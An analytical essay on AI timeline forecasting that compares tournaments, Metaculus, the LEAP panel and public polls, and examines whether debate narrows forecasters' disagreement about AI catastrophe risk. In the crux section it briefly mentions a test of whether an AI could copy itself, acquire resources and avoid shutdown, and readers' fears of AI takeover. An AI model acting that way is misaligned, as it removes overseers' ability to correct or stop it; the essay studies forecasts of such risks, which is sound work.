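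Combining forecasts helped more than expertise did. The median forecast was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than the individual ones. For example, if the true value is 60 and three people guess 30, 55 and 90, they miss by about 22 on average, but their median misses by only 5 because the extreme guesses on either side drop out. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median also can't remove an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, as happened with the olympiad.

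The organisers had hoped to use the short-range results to decide whose long-range views to trust. They compared each person's accuracy with the risk that person assigned to various catastrophes by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. So the results don't show that better forecasters are either more or less worried about AI. The correlations may be low partly because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If luck accounts for much of the difference in scores, a real link between skill and long-range views would be hard to see.

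The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question will be better by less than 0.01 if he hasn't, while the experts' will be better by about 0.15 if he has.

### Other forecasts of benchmarks

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament weren't the first to underestimate AI's progress in mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged for paid forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks for the following June and for later years. He published the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters had expected the best MATH score to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%. They had expected 57% on MMLU, and the best score was 68%. The score for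 recognising actions in videos was slightly above the forecast. Progress was slower than they expected on the fourth benchmark, which measured whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

The 50% score on MATH came from a Google model announced at the end of June 2022. Participants in the XPT could revise their forecasts until 31 October, four months later, but they still gave low probabilities to the MATH score that followed. A single large surprise on the same benchmark apparently wasn't enough to correct their forecasts.

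In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament with 111 questions about AI progress and prize money for good forecasts. Some questions came due after six months and others after more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had a clear answer.

For most questions the forecast was a curve over possible values, so one can look at where on the curve the true value fell. If forecasters have no bias, it should fall in the upper half about as often as in the lower half. Over all 69 questions it did. But this was because errors in different categories cancelled out:

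- On benchmarks, AI did better than Metaculus expected.
- On computing power and the number of research papers, the true values were lower than Metaculus expected.
- On economic indicators they were slightly lower too, but that could be chance.

This is consistent with AI getting better at tests faster than people expect while its effects elsewhere lag behind, but there are reasons to be cautious. Some of the computing questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, not for AI. The largest errors about computing power came from a temporary rise in the price of graphics chips, which cryptocurrency miners were also buying. The number of new papers over six months depends on when conferences have their deadlines. Nearly all of the resolved questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Nobody else had thoroughly checked the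 analysis.

Metaculus' accuracy in this tournament was modest. Its score for such questions compares the forecast with a flat curve that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The average score was 0.70, which means forecasts typically put about 1.6 times as much probability around the true value as the flat curve did. The average for all questions of this type on the site was 2.17, or about 4.5 times as much. A Metaculus employee objected that the comparison was unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual for the site.

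About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat curve, which may be better than it sounds. The same employee gave the example of predicting the sum of two dice. Someone who knows the exact odds gives 7 the highest probability and 2 and 12 the lowest, so if the dice show 2, a flat guess over the eleven possible sums would have done better. Even someone who knows the exact odds beats the flat guess only two times out of three.

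Forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. Forecasts were also no more accurate on questions with more forecasters (the range was about 25 to 100 people). The first result is encouraging, but two years is short compared with the decades in most AI timelines.

Metaculus forecasters also haven't always erred in the same direction. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak signs that they had expected too much progress. An earlier set of 34 questions, answered by top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, showed no visible bias. People who say that forecasters always underestimate AI are generalising from benchmarks, mostly since about 2021.

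EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied, but there were consistent overestimates or underestimates in some areas with large consequences. So someone who cites a platform's good calibration in support of its AGI date needs to show that it also holds for questions about AI.

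### The monthly panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month it sends questions to AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Sarma and colleagues think its main advantage is that it asks the same people repeatedly, which may help separate real changes of mind from noise. It will also build a record for each panellist on AI questions alone, which neither the AI Impacts surveys nor the 2022 tournament offers.

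Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from differences between people, and the other half from how unsure each person is. Someone who reads only one expert's forecast therefore misses much of the variation, even if that expert is honest about the uncertainty. Most of the experts expect much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do.

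The panel's most recent AGI forecast comes from its eighth wave of questions, asked between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but expect it in 2047 if it happens. The survey sets a high bar for AGI, which must outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost.

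The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition that is lost if the result is quoted as "experts say 2050". Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the probability of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), which happens in about 2057 on a straight line between 2050 and 2065. Including that chance therefore moves the median about seven years later, though this is only approximate because it combines medians from two questions.

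LEAP's first report also had a wording problem. The institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would, among other things, write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days or weeks. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose that scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Someone who was sure that a quarter of the panel would wrongly choose "rapid" would answer 25%, despite seeing no chance of the scenario itself. After readers pointed this out in November 2025, the institute changed the wording.

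Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, later objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) to people calling the superforecasters "bullish" about when AI would beat a benchmark of forecasting skill. It argued that the full LEAP report was more nuanced than the institute's blog post. The company has a commercial interest in that question, but the advice to read the full report is sound.

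### How the panel's early forecasts have done

Some of LEAP's forecasts can already be checked, and those on benchmarks underestimated progress, as forecasts did in 2022. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming tasks, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

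The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was measured on a very small test. A reader pointed out that it had only 15 hard problems, so each is worth almost 7 percentage points, and 33% means five solved. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than those models had together. The experts' forecast was still too low, but by a few problems.

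*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares more of these forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and is a LEAP panellist. He gives a higher figure for LiveCodeBench Pro, 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which he says was well above the average in every group.

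On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, he had predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Revenue forecasts were also low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. He thinks only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Calling that slightly optimistic is generous, since 18 months is three times as long as six. Todd also chose which forecasts to review, and his overall conclusion supports his 2025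 argument that AGI could well come by 2030. But he reports his own errors too, including a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, which may prove too high. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

Todd names a mistake in his own reasoning that may explain part of the pattern. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a gain of two points, when it is better understood as a doubling. If the doubling continues, the next three scores are 8%, 16% and 32%. Someone who adds two points each time expects 6%, 8% and 10%. Both of them are extending a trend, so advice to "follow the trend" doesn't settle much until they agree on which one. (The doubling has to stop before 100%, of course, and a forecaster who ignores that will err in the other direction.)

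Mathematics produced the largest gap here as well. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027. If mathematicians accept the solution that OpenAI presented in September 2026, and credit the AI with it, his Brier score on that question will be 0.86. The LEAP forecast is harder to fault because a 60% chance by 2040 is compatible with a fair chance of early success, and we can't tell how much of that 60% the experts had placed on 2026.

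LEAP has published two more survey waves since its forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and both asked about AI's consequences instead. The later one ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters and the public expect a smaller difference between the two scenarios.

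### Does the public expect AI sooner or later than experts?

Polls from 2017 and 2018 found that lay people expected human-level AI much sooner than experts did. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, surveyed about 300 experts in AI and robotics and about 550 readers of an online article on AI. His paper *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2018) defines HLMI less strictly than AI Impacts does, as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2039 among the readers, 2061 among the AI experts and 2065 among the robotics experts.

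Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found a larger difference when they polled 2,000 American adults in June 2018. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports that the median respondent gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, more than thirty years earlier than the date in the 2016 survey of AI researchers.

Researchers have since moved towards the public's old answers. The forecast of 2042 in AI Impacts' latest survey is much closer to the 2039 forecast by Walsh's readers than to the 2061 forecast by his AI experts, even though AI Impacts' definition is harder to meet. This doesn't show that the readers knew something the experts didn't, because HLMI hasn't arrived and people who expect every new technology soon would have given the same answer.

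In LEAP, the public now predicts later dates than experts and superforecasters do. The April and May 2026 wave used a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Respondents predicted when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

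The panel also predicted the longest horizon, at the same success rate, by the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. From the two answers one can work out how quickly each group expects the horizon to double, before and after the end of 2026:

| Group | Expected by end of 2026 | Expected date of 8 hours | Doubling time until end of 2026 | Doubling time after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
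| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 20 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 3 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 8 years |

The calculation treats each date as the end of the year and combines medians from separate questions, so its results may not match what any single panellist believed. Still, the groups nearly agree about 2026, and almost all of the difference between 2028 and 2037 comes from what they expect after that. All three expect a sharp slowdown. They may have had reasons for this, such as limits on money or data, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. The contradictory answers about economic growth in the 2022 tournament make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

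On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the other two medians.

The public expects less from AI on other questions too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public 35%.

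*How fast is AI going to develop?* (Klement, 2026) summarises a separate study of 401 members of the public, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 69 economists and 38 superforecasters. The public and the AI specialists were both somewhat more inclined than the superforecasters to expect rapid progress by 2030. The ranking of the groups therefore depends on the question and the sample, even among studies done at about the same time, so it would be wrong to conclude that experts and the public have simply changed places since 2018.

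These polls asked very different questions. Walsh asked about machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human. Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Both standards are easier to meet than HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys, which covers every task. LEAP asked about software tasks and a technical measure, the 80% time horizon, that most people have never heard of. Someone unfamiliar with that measure may choose a distant year out of caution, but may give an early date for "machines as intelligent as people" after seeing ChatGPT write an essay.

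The samples also differ. Walsh's lay respondents had chosen to read an article about AI. LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research, weighted to match the American population. Weighting can correct for too many graduates or too few older people, but not for the interest that made people keep answering surveys. Hacker News readers differ from both groups. They know more about software than most of the public but have no forecasting record, and none of these polls measured what they expect.

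Comparisons within a poll are safer because everyone answered the same question in the same month. Walsh's readers expected HLMI earlier than his experts did, and the public in LEAP expects eight-hour tasks later than its experts do. Someone would have to ask a similar sample one of the old questions today to find out whether lay opinion has changed.

The only direct measurement of the public's accuracy comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which gave questions from the 2022 tournament to a sample of educated members of the public. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is the distance between the middle of the field and the 3rd percentile, and about ten times the gap between the tournament's own groups. This result is a good reason to prefer experts or superforecasters on questions that come due within a few years, but it combines all subjects, from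 nuclear weapons to carbon capture. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened in the four AI results, so a less skilled group could have scored better on those simply by spreading its guesses more widely.

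## Whether argument brings forecasts closer to the truth

Comment threads are a poor place to test whether argument improves forecasts, because few commenters state a probability. Researchers have tried to test this better by paying people to discuss their forecasts for weeks and recording their beliefs before and after. The two largest such studies on AI were mainly about the risk of catastrophe, not when human-level AI will arrive. They are still relevant to timelines because an AI catastrophe and human-level AI are both unprecedented events that may be decades away.

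### Four months of paid persuasion

The 2022 tournament that supplied the accuracy results in the previous section was also an experiment in persuasion. Its call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. It had four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
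2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to deal with each other's arguments.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words. Their teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners got cash prizes. Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes this in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He read the discussions as they happened and found their quality very uneven. Sometimes one person pointed out a fact that another had forgotten, and the other revised their forecast.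 In other exchanges, an expert cited a philosopher's estimate of the risk, a superforecaster replied that this was only one man's opinion, and they got no further.

Karger concluded that "persuasion was largely a wash". The AI experts did lower their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between them more than halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. But the experts' estimate was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and still about 8 times at the end, so by that measure the two groups did not converge much.

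It's also unclear how much of this was persuasion. Karger mentions that news about AI safety during those months could have reassured the experts. He also distrusts the result's statistical significance, because people who have been talking to each other don't give independent forecasts. Many more experts than superforecasters dropped out, and if those who left were more worried than those who stayed, the experts' median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

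A much quicker intervention had a far larger effect on members of the public. In a separate survey, their median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten events with known low probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, although some respondents seem to have just picked the lowest number on offer. At the time of the interview, nobody had tried this on the experts or superforecasters, who are probably more used to small probabilities. But if it changed their estimates by even a hundredth as much, a good part of the numbers they spent months debating would reflect how they express small probabilities, which arguments about AI would not correct.

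### Why the two sides might not have moved

This is surprising in theory. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a result by the game theorist Robert Aumann. If rational people start with identical prior beliefs, and the probability each now gives is common knowledge among them, those probabilities must be the same. For such people, learning that a competent person disagrees is itself evidence. But real people rarely have identical priors, and they certainly don't on whether machines will wipe out humanity.

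Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another explanation, which is that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when no event would soon prove them wrong. Strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were about the distant future.

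I'm less sure about the extreme long-range forecasts than about the overestimates, since a perfectly honest forecaster could produce the same pattern.

Someone who expects AI's abilities to grow exponentially would also predict little danger by 2030 and a great deal by 2100. Karger makes a similar point in the interview, that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start. It is harder to explain the believers' overestimates of other people's worry by exponential growth. Those overestimates suggest that the believers hadn't fully understood how unconvinced the other side was.

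### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more structure. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were experts referred by the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common, and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks both groups read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

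The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Debate may explain only part of the concerned group's five-point drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which they would presumably have noticed without the project.

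One reader objected that most of the AI takeovers he feared would leave the economy intact and millions of people alive, and so wouldn't count. The institute had also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, for which the median forecast was 1% among the sceptics and 32% in the other group. A looser definition therefore raises the sceptics' median a good deal but leaves most of the gap between the groups.

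Participants also looked for cruxes, in this case questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. To judge a candidate, one needs three numbers from each person: the chance that the event happens, and the chance of catastrophe if it does and if it doesn't. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant at 25% who thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance. If it happens, she drops to 6.2%, and if not, she rises to 29.7%. These average to her current forecast, as they should:

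$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\% .$$

At least half of each group had a question that, by the institute's rating, was roughly 5–10% or more as useful as an oracle telling them whether the catastrophe will happen.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. (Neither side can expect its own forecast to move on average, but each can expect the other's to, because they disagree about what METR will find.)

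This is so little because the sceptics thought the finding very unlikely. According to Karger, they gave it about a 1% chance, and it would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1%. Those figures imply that if METR finds nothing, their forecast will fall only to about 0.09%.

### Where discussion does help

The best-known evidence that discussion improves forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, reports that the project's lead over the other research groups increased substantially in the second year, after it put its superforecasters together in elite teams. But the members of those teams were chosen for doing well the year before, so the larger lead may reflect selection as well as discussion. Mellers and colleagues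 (2014) provide a better test in *Psychological strategies for winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament*, which the company cites. They randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to work alone or in teams, and the teams were more accurate.

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, everyone gives a private estimate, a coordinator circulates the estimates and often the reasons without names, and everyone revises, usually two or three times. Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on the method in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. In 12 studies, Delphi groups beat a plain average of estimates from people who hadn't conferred; they lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary group discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Many of these experiments used students and questions with known answers, so they were very different from asking AI researchers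 to make predictions about 2050.

Why bother with a private estimate first? Discussion can make people's errors more alike, and averaging then cancels less of them. If each of $n$ people has a typical error of $\sigma$, and any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}} .$$

If ten people's forecasts are each typically off by ten years and their errors are independent, the average of the forecasts is typically off by 3.2 years. If discussion raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5 without making the individual forecasts more accurate, the average is typically off by 7.4 years. At that correlation, discussion would have to cut each person's typical error from ten years to about 4.3 for the average to be as accurate as before. People who forecast AI read many of the same papers, so their errors are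 probably correlated before they start talking, and discussion would then harm the average less than in this example.

The 2022 tournament had a private first stage too, so a lack of independent estimates can't explain why its participants still disagreed. That criticism fits comment threads better, where people usually read the top replies before writing their own. The tournament lacked feedback on its long-range questions. Good Judgment's forecasters predicted elections, protests and the price of gold, and found out within months who had been right, so a team could learn which members to listen to. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned before the tournament began that feedback on the accuracy of existential risk forecasts comes slowly and that good short-term proxies are hard to find.

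Payment can supply some of the missing incentive. In an experiment that Karger describes, 500 members of the public gave forecasts without pay, 500 earned money for accuracy, and 500 earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say, as in the tournament's reciprocal scoring. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group. But those questions resolved soon enough for the researchers to check the answers, which they can't do for a question about 2100.

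Short-term questions alone don't settle the long-term debate either. When both sides expect the same next five years, the outcomes are little help in judging which side is right. The tournament's participants gave surprisingly similar short-range forecasts even when they disagreed about the risks by 2100, and the experts and superforecasters turned out about equally accurate.

### Debate without agreement

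A defender of debate can reply that a good argument is meant to show people what they disagree about, not to make them agree. Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration in their own fields often say something similar. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. One scholar in this last group said the studies had shown when his collaborator's intuition held and when his own did. These are self-reports, and the scholars could run a study together and look at the result, which the AI groups could not do.

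In the AI collaboration, the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. So their large disagreement about risk was partly about what happens after powerful AI arrives, not whether it arrives this century. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The institute admits that this question was imperfect, since it would also cover a future in which people happily hand decisions to AI advisers. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI and the sceptics gave 30%, which is a much smaller gap than the one between their risk estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

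They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics mostly wanted to see confirmed in real systems. A reader of the institute's summary questioned whether this is a general difference in worldview. It looks more like special pleading if the concerned group trusts long arguments only when they are about AI.

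The reply is therefore reasonable, up to a point. A sceptic who says a demonstration would shift his view tells the other side what to look for and makes it harder for himself to dismiss it later. But the two groups' best cruxes were mostly different. The concerned group's were about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power, so settling one group's question would often leave the other unmoved. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which take up much of the public argument, weren't strong cruxes for either group. They might be stronger in a debate about arrival dates, where a capability test bears more directly on the question, but this project didn't examine that.

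Both groups were asked whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030, and this question was highly informative for both. The institute thinks this is mostly because a peer's change of mind would signal surprising new information, though deference may explain some of it.

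## Whether past failures justify dismissing new forecasts

Many people in debates about AI timelines reject a forecast outright, without looking for cruxes. They say that human-level AI has always been twenty years away, that the people predicting it profit from doing so, or that whatever a machine has just mastered never needed intelligence. All three replies contain some truth, but people draw stronger conclusions from them than they justify.

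### "It has always been twenty years away"

In a 2017 MetaFilter thread, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one user complained that AI had been "ten years away for much longer than I have been alive". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, makes a similar point about humanoid robots in his annual review of his predictions, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He reproduces a slide from his 1998 talks and says that today's humanoid-robot companies use much the same sales pitch. One of their chief executives expects the robots to be in 10% of American homes by 2030. If the pitch is 28 years old and the product still hasn't arrived, it's reasonable to ask what the new forecasters know that the old ones didn't.

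How much should a run of failures count? Suppose that a reader who has heard no forecasts gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in any twenty-year period. A group of forecasters then announces that it will arrive within twenty years. If they are well informed, such announcements come true 70% of the time. If they are only guessing, the chance stays at 10%. She thinks the two are equally likely, so the announcement raises her estimate to 40%:

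$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.4 .$$

The twenty years pass without human-level AI. The group makes the same prediction twice more, and it fails twice more. Well-informed forecasters would fail three times in a row with a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%, and guessers with a probability of 0.9³, or 72.9%. Her trust in the group therefore falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.027}{0.027 + 0.729} \approx 3.6\% .$$

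The fourth time the group predicts human-level AI within twenty years, she gives its forecast almost no weight. Her estimate rises only to 12%, compared with the 10% she would have given if the group had never made a forecast.

Past failures alone can't justify her going below 10%. For that, the group's announcements would have to be evidence against arrival, and nobody has shown that AI forecasters are wrong that reliably. She may have other reasons to go lower. As an earlier section showed, sixty years without human-level AI suggest that the yearly chance is small, but that evidence would be just as strong if nobody had made any predictions.

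| What the reader knows when she hears "within twenty years" | Trust in the forecasters | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier predictions | 50% | 40% |
| Three failures in three separate periods | 3.6% | 12% |
| Three failures in the same period | 25% | 25% |
| Three failures in separate periods, but an even chance that the new forecasters have different and untested evidence | 27% | 26% |

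The third row matters because famous failures overlap. Good's predictions of 1978 and 1979 and Simon's of 1980 all failed because of the same two decades, so they are closer to one failure than to three. (The row treats them as exactly one.)

In the last row, the old forecasters' bad record counts only partly against the new ones. Whether this is fair depends on what the new forecasts are based on. Some draw on measurements that Simon didn't have, such as METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One of them, who worked at a leading AI company, said of METR's trend that "you can put it on a calendar", and guessed that 40-hour tasks were perhaps five doublings away.

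Moravec also had a measured trend, but his forecast still needed an argument that enough hardware would lead to AI. A forecast based on task length needs a similar argument. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. An even chance seems fair, given that the evidence is new but part of the reasoning is old.

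### Confident denials that failed

People who dismiss new technologies have their own record of failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives three examples in the essay that the MetaFilter thread was about, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017):

- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later.
- In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from splitting atoms "moonshine".
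- In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first one.

Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether it is two years away or decades away, so an expert who sees no route to AGI has told us little about when someone else will find one. He doesn't claim that a forecast of "fifty years" is a sign that something is two years away, since people also called powered flight decades away when it really was.

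Yudkowsky also uses Rutherford to make a point about tools. Splitting atoms in 1933 was slow and laborious, which made the idea of using them as a power source look absurd. He thinks AI researchers make a similar mistake when they judge the future by how hard their work is today. When he asked on Twitter how long it takes for something the whole field can barely do to become a week's work for one graduate student, the most common answer was five years.

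An obvious objection is that Yudkowsky picked his examples by hand from technologies that arrived. Suppose experts say of 100 proposed technologies that each is fifty years away, and three of them arrive within five years. The experts were right about the next five years in 97 cases, but only their three mistakes become famous quotations. Brooks's lists contain candidates for the other 97, such as the Hyperloop, a scheme for very fast travel between cities, and the last Hyperloop company has gone out of business. The MetaFilter user thought that AI in particular had "the exact opposite problem" from Yudkowsky's examples. Three anecdotes can't show that expert denials are uninformative, because that depends on how often experts make them when a technology really is far away.

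The anecdotes do show that leading experts can fail to foresee a breakthrough that they themselves will make two or three years later. This isn't necessarily bad judgement. A reader of the essay compared it to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait stays the same after every failed roll, as it would if human-level AI had a constant chance of arriving each year.

Yudkowsky's argument also counts against confident short timelines. He thinks most claims that AGI is far away, or near, are not based on any model, and that people can rarely predict the timing of big developments more than a year or two ahead. He recalls asking a conference panel that had agreed AGI was very far off to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists answered. One said emptying a dishwasher without breaking the dishes,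 and the other said scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, the language puzzles that Metaculus also used. A few months later a new method scored up to 70% on the schemas, so the second prediction still held, but probably by a smaller margin than the panelist had expected.

### Who gains from an early date

*The Ghost in the Goalpost*, a 2026 blog post, accuses forecasters of self-interest, finding that the closer people are to raising capital, the sooner they expect AGI. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* extends the charge to people who warn about AI's dangers, arguing that they have helped the industry as much as anyone.

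The leaders' dates are early. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collects several from late 2024 and 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably come before the end of Donald Trump's presidential term. The median dates from the superforecasters and experts on the LEAP panel, most of whom are not raising money for a company, were about twenty years later.

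We would expect a gap that wide if leaders were talking up their companies, but also if they knew something outsiders didn't. Forecasts from employees who aren't speaking to investors would be a better test. One commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* said he wouldn't take car company chief executives seriously as forecasters of their own industry, but would consider what their workers said off the record, allowing for some bias.

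The interviews by Field and colleagues come close to that, because the participants were anonymous. They included seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to AI that automates AI research. The academics' views varied more, and several of them saw major obstacles. The former employees were divided.

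The company researchers had little to gain from misleading an interviewer who wouldn't name them, so they probably believed what they said. That counts against the charge that people in the industry know their forecasts are hype, but it doesn't rule out sincere bias. Several participants mentioned that strong believers in AI tend to leave universities for these companies, which would produce a difference of opinion between the two groups even if nobody's salary affected their judgement. One researcher gave a different explanation, that people inside the companies had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false.

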